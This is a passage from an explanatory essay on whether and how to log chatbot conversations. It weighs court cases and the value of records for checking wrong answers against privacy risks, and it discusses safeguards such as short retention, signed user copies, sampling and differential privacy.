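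Public records requests let outsiders check what an official relied on, but they usually come after the decision. They also depend on someone thinking to ask and on the agency having kept the chat. If the official used a personal account, the agency may have nothing to search.

Courts can make companies pay for their chatbots' errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that a traveler could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a full-fare ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but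 the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website over another.

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is easier to hold a company to a statement about its own prices than to a general assistant's answer on any subject. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong, and because the journalist who got the answer hadn't believed it. A patient who believed an answer that gave the wrong dose might have a stronger case, but would need a record of the answer.

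### What a useful log contains

To investigate a wrong answer, a reviewer needs more than the answer:

| Item in the log | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the earlier conversation | Whether the user's wording or a previous reply led the model astray |
| The exact answer | What the user actually read |
| Any stored memories and hidden instructions the software added | Whether personalization or the provider's own rules caused the error |
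| The sources retrieved, with their text at the time | Whether a page was wrong or the model misread it |
| The model version and settings | Which system to test and repair |
| The time | Whether the answer was out of date, and who else may have received it |

Running a saved prompt again when someone complains may not reproduce the original answer. The model picks its words partly at random, web pages change, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. Even a setting that always takes the most likely next word does not guarantee the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of an open model with that setting. Asked 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, the model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 words or word fragments, but then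 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

The cause was the way computers round numbers. Adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order stayed fixed, and all 1,000 replies then matched. Most users cannot tell whether their provider does this.

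The model version is still worth recording, because a reviewer who has the old model and the full prompt can run the prompt repeatedly to see whether the error recurs. The original reply has to come from the log.

### Who keeps the log

The choice of who holds a log determines which errors it can reveal:

| Kept by | Who can normally read it | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user and anyone they show it to | Second opinions, complaints and lawsuits | Nobody can compare it with other users' answers |
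| The provider | Authorized staff | Finding one error in many users' chats | The company decides what to look for |
| An independent body | Its own reviewers, under published rules | Comparing companies and checking their claims | It creates another store of sensitive data |

Courts can order any of the three to hand over what they have. The AI Act will let authorities request a provider's logs for a high-risk system if they give reasons, and European privacy law already lets users ask a company for a copy of their own data. Neither rule gives a university researcher or a pharmacists' association access to other people's chats.

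US aviation has a partial model for an independent body. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalize them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. But pilots choose what to report, whereas a log of chats would include things users never meant to tell anyone else.

### The case against keeping logs

Once a log exists, its owner can't guarantee how others will use it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and they thought deleted chats might contain copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order required it to keep the deleted chats of most consumers and many business customers, almost none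 of whom had any connection to the lawsuit.

The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but a conversation about a rare disease, a small town and a divorce may still identify the person who wrote it. If a law required medical chats to be stored so that experts could check doses, insurers and divorce lawyers might ask courts for the records.

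Professional records carry legal protections that chats mostly lack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the confidentiality of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. The comparison with doctors that opened this objection therefore also works against logging, because society limits who may read the records it asks doctors to keep.

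People have exposed their own chats by accident. In July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health and relationships. Users had created a link and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many evidently did not understand what this meant. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button came with no warning that chats could become discoverable.

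Companies also lose control of data. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database unprotected, with more than a million log entries, including chat histories. The worst precedent comes from psychotherapy, where a hacker stole the notes of about 33,000 patients of the Finnish company Vastaamo and in 2020 blackmailed patients individually.

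Even a log that never leaks may change what people ask. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly after the revelations of US internet surveillance in June 2013 and then kept declining. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble. Outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell.

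People can hold back even when they don't fear the police. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and displayed more sadness, than those who believed a human was. This suggests that some people tell a chatbot things they would keep from a doctor, and that they could stop if they thought a human might review the conversation. But an accuracy reviewer is somewhat different from a spy agency or a live observer, so logging might deter fewer people than these studies imply.

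Logging could lose its benefit by deterring even a small share of people from asking. Alcohol can make methotrexate more dangerous to the liver, and a heavy drinker who takes the drug may be ashamed to ask about it. Suppose 10,000 such patients would ask a chatbot and 90 percent would get the right warning. If logging helped the provider raise this to 95 percent but led one patient in ten not to ask, the number who received the warning would fall from 9,000 to 8,550. Logging would increase that number only if it deterred fewer than about one patient in 19.

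### Keeping less

The simplest safeguard is to delete logs soon after the chat. A deleted chat can't leak, and a court can't order a company to produce it, though a court can order the company to stop deleting logs, as one did with OpenAI. How long to keep logs depends on how long errors take to show. A patient who mistakenly takes methotrexate daily instead of weekly may fall ill within weeks, when a log kept for six months would normally still exist. Someone who gets bad tax advice may learn of it only in an audit years later, after the log has been deleted.

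User-held copies could cover those slower cases. The provider would give the user a file with the full record and a *digital signature*, a code that the provider's software calculates from the text with a secret key. Anyone could use the matching public key to confirm that the provider had issued the record and that nobody had changed it. The provider could then delete its own copy. Signed files would have settled which of the widely shared AI Overview screenshots were fakes. Moffatt's screenshot was enough for one tribunal, but most users don't save an answer unless they already doubt it, so the software would have to save the file automatically.

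Signed copies don't help a provider find patterns, but storing a random sample of replies could. If the provider keeps one reply in a thousand and 10,000 people a week are told the wrong methotrexate dose, each week's sample will contain about ten of those replies. If only 100 people a week are told the wrong dose, the first such reply enters the sample after about ten weeks on average, when about 1,000 people have already read the error. A provider could sample questions about drugs more heavily, but those are the chats that people most want to keep private. Reviewers would also need to sort the sample by subject and send the drug chats to a pharmacist who could recognize the error.

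Providers can also analyze chats without showing them to staff, as Anthropic did with Clio. *Differential privacy* goes further by adding random noise to published totals, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's chat was in the data. For any two sets of chats, D and D′, that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S, the published result M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

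A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. If a provider counts the users its AI told to take methotrexate daily, the standard method for that level of privacy typically shifts the total by about two. That shift is negligible in a count of 10,000 but hides a count of three, so the method works well for measuring widespread errors and is nearly useless for rare ones. It also protects only the published total. The provider's software still has to read the chats, and someone has to suspect that "daily" is an error before anyone can count how often it was given.

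A reviewer may not need to keep the user's chat when an error is a recurring one. After finding a wrong dose in a sample of chats, the reviewer can write a new question about an imaginary patient and check that it produces the same mistake. The provider can then delete the original chat and publish the invented question as a test for outside experts and other companies to run on their own systems.
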